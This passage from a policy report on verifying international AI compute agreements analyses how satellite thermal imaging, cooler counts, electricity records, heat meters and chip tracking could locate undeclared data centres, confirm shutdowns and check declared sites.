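$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 4{,}999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.4\%$$

The analyst can then apply a second test to the flagged buildings, and a third test to those still flagged. If all three tests have the same error rates and are independent, each one removes 95% of the remaining false alarms.

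| Tests passed | Ordinary buildings still flagged | Chance that a flagged building is the undeclared site | Chance that the undeclared site is still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.4% | 95% |
| 2 | 12 | 7% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 58% | 86% |

Combining independent tests can therefore turn a nearly useless result into a strong lead. However, requiring a building to pass every test raises the chance of missing the undeclared site from 5% with one test to 14% with three.

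No published test of thermal imaging supports a 95% catch rate for unknown sites. Jing, for example, found that night temperatures directly over working data centres near Tokyo barely changed. An owner who expected surveillance would also choose a site and equipment that are harder to detect, which would lower the rate further.

### Why the heat signals fail together

Two tests are independent only if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Thermal images and cooler counts are not independent, because both depend on how a site rejects its heat. Many of the buildings that a cooler count wrongly flags will be factories with large cooling systems. Those systems are warm when running, so a thermal image will often flag the same factories.

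If the cooler count flags 250 ordinary buildings and the thermal image also wrongly flags half of them, about 125 false alarms remain. The chance that a building flagged by both tests is the undeclared site is then only 0.7%, up from 0.4% with the cooler count alone. It would have been 7% if the two tests were independent. Adding an electricity test that is independent of the other two would raise the chance from 0.7% to 12%, compared with 58% if all three were independent.

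The two heat tests can also miss the same site. For example, a site that discharges its heat into a river may have few outdoor coolers and none that are warm. An analyst might investigate any building that either test flags. If each test misses 5% of undeclared sites, the analyst would overlook only one site in 400 when the misses are independent, but nearly one in 20 when discharges like this cause most of them.

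Heat reuse usually has a weaker effect, because it can hide a site's heat from a thermal image taken in winter, but an analyst can still count the backup coolers. A site that could rely on the heating company to always take its heat might install fewer backup coolers, which would make the cooler count less informative as well as the thermal image.

Electricity supply provides more independent evidence, because sending heat to a river or a heating network does not reduce the power the computers draw. Gas turbines can keep a site off the utility's meter, but their exhaust is easy to see in a thermal image. Monitoring both electricity and heat can therefore detect some sites that monitoring only one would miss.

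Combining satellite images with power monitoring probably narrows the list more than either does alone, as Koopmanschap and Barten say, but their claim that the two are independent is too strong. A chip factory has large coolers, warm surfaces and a steady load, so it could pass all three tests. Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI sites even more closely. If 20 of the 5,000 candidates were mines that passed each test as often as an AI site would, about 17 of them would pass all three, and the chance that a flagged building was the undeclared AI site would fall from 58% to about 5%. A reliable register of mines or a visit to each site would help with this problem, but more thermal images would not help much.

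### Choosing where to inspect

Even a 5% chance can justify an inspection if the list is short. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses satellite images to plan its visits and to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities. A compute-monitoring regime could likewise rank buildings by their coolers, warmth and electricity use, remove those it can explain, and inspect the rest in order.

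The fewer inspections states allow, the better the ranking would have to be. New START, an arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need about 14 years to visit every building that one test flags in the 5,000-building example. The two overlapping heat tests would reduce this to seven years, and two independent tests would reduce it to about nine months. If the host government provided electricity records, they could therefore save inspectors far more time than a second heat test.

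A government could also start from a register instead of a search. Scher and Thiergart suggest a possible rule requiring every data centre that uses more than 1 MW to be registered, which they think would cover thousands to tens of thousands of sites. Analysts could then compare the register with satellite images and utility records, and ask about any large cooling plant or steady load that did not match an entry. Some mismatches would result from carelessness or mistakes, so a mismatch alone would not prove a violation.

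### Checking a declared site

Heat and power are more useful at a declared site, where inspectors know the equipment and can install their own meters. In one check, which Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with the actual draw to look for signs of undeclared chips.

The accuracy of this check depends on where the meter is. Suppose an owner declares 100 MW of computing equipment, and the meter for the whole site reads 120 MW. Because the PUE is uncertain, the IT equipment could be drawing anywhere from 83 to 110 MW, as calculated earlier. The reading is consistent with the declaration, but also with another 10 MW of computing equipment, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A meter on the supply to the computer halls would remove most of this uncertainty, because it would exclude the outdoor cooling.

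At a liquid-cooled site, a heat meter on the water loop can provide a second check on the electricity readings. If the flow reading is off by 2%, a 10 K temperature rise is off by 0.2 K, and the two errors are unrelated, the combined error is about 3%, or 3 MW at a 100 MW site. Once inspectors add any heat that leaves through the air, the heat and electricity readings should nearly match over a day, so an owner who falsified one would also have to falsify the other. The EU's annual reports are too infrequent for this check.

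Matching totals do not prove a declaration is complete. Scher and Thiergart warn that power accounting is difficult if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI and other equipment. Chips also draw less power when idle, so inspectors would need to know how heavily the declared chips were being used at the time of the reading.

Baker and colleagues would place sensors much closer to the chips. Computers that both sides trust would rerun samples of the declared work, while sensor readings would help show whether that work accounted for all the computing. Precise results might require a sensor for every AI chip, so millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper, but more undeclared computing could go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues consider power measurements alone too coarse to show which kind of AI development a site is doing.

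### Confirming a shutdown

An agreement may require a data centre to shut down, for example while inspectors resolve a dispute. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe Article VII of the draft agreement, states would switch off chips whose use they could not verify, and inspectors would continuously confirm that the chips stayed off. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a shutdown using the site's power draw and knowledge of any on-site generators, or potentially thermal imaging.

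Thermal imaging can show that most of a large site has stopped, but may not show whether a small part is still running. Suppose a 100 MW site has 5,000 square metres of cooler surface that is normally 15 K warmer than its surroundings. The owner shuts down all but 5 MW, which could power about 5,000 H100-equivalents. If all the remaining heat goes through a few coolers, about 250 square metres will still be 15 K warmer, and HotSat-2 could probably detect this. If the heat is spread over all the coolers, they might be less than 1 K warmer, which is below the satellite's stated sensitivity.

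An electricity meter would easily show a 5 MW load and could record it day and night. Inspectors would have to allow for lighting, security systems and any computers permitted to keep running. They would also need to check on-site generators and fuel supplies.

A thermal image is still useful if the host refuses access to the meter. Warm coolers at a supposedly closed site would justify an immediate question. Cold coolers are good supporting evidence of closure if earlier images showed the same coolers warm in similar weather. They are much weaker evidence at a site that supplies a heating network, but if such a site has closed, its heat meter should fall to zero along with its electricity meter.

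### What chip records and inspections must cover

Sites too small to find by heat or power still need chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. A regime could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored facility. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers could confirm the tracking records.

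Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each could together train a large model. They consider a load of about 6 MW too small to be a useful sign of a secret site. They think a state willing to break an agreement could accept a 30% higher cost for dividing the work. Tracking chips avoids this problem because the records include every chip, wherever its owner installs it.

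Records of new chips do not show where the chips that companies have already sold are, including perhaps a million with no traceable owner. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the regime controls all new chips, it needs to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Satellite images and utility records would help inspectors find the larger sites in that search. They would have to find most of the smaller sites through sales records and people who know about them.

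Many of the stronger checks are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but might be able to within a few years with a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade checks based on chips and attached devices until researchers solve several technical problems, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner. Thermal satellites and electricity meters already exist. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on access to sites and staff, and heat and power data would help inspectors decide where to go first.
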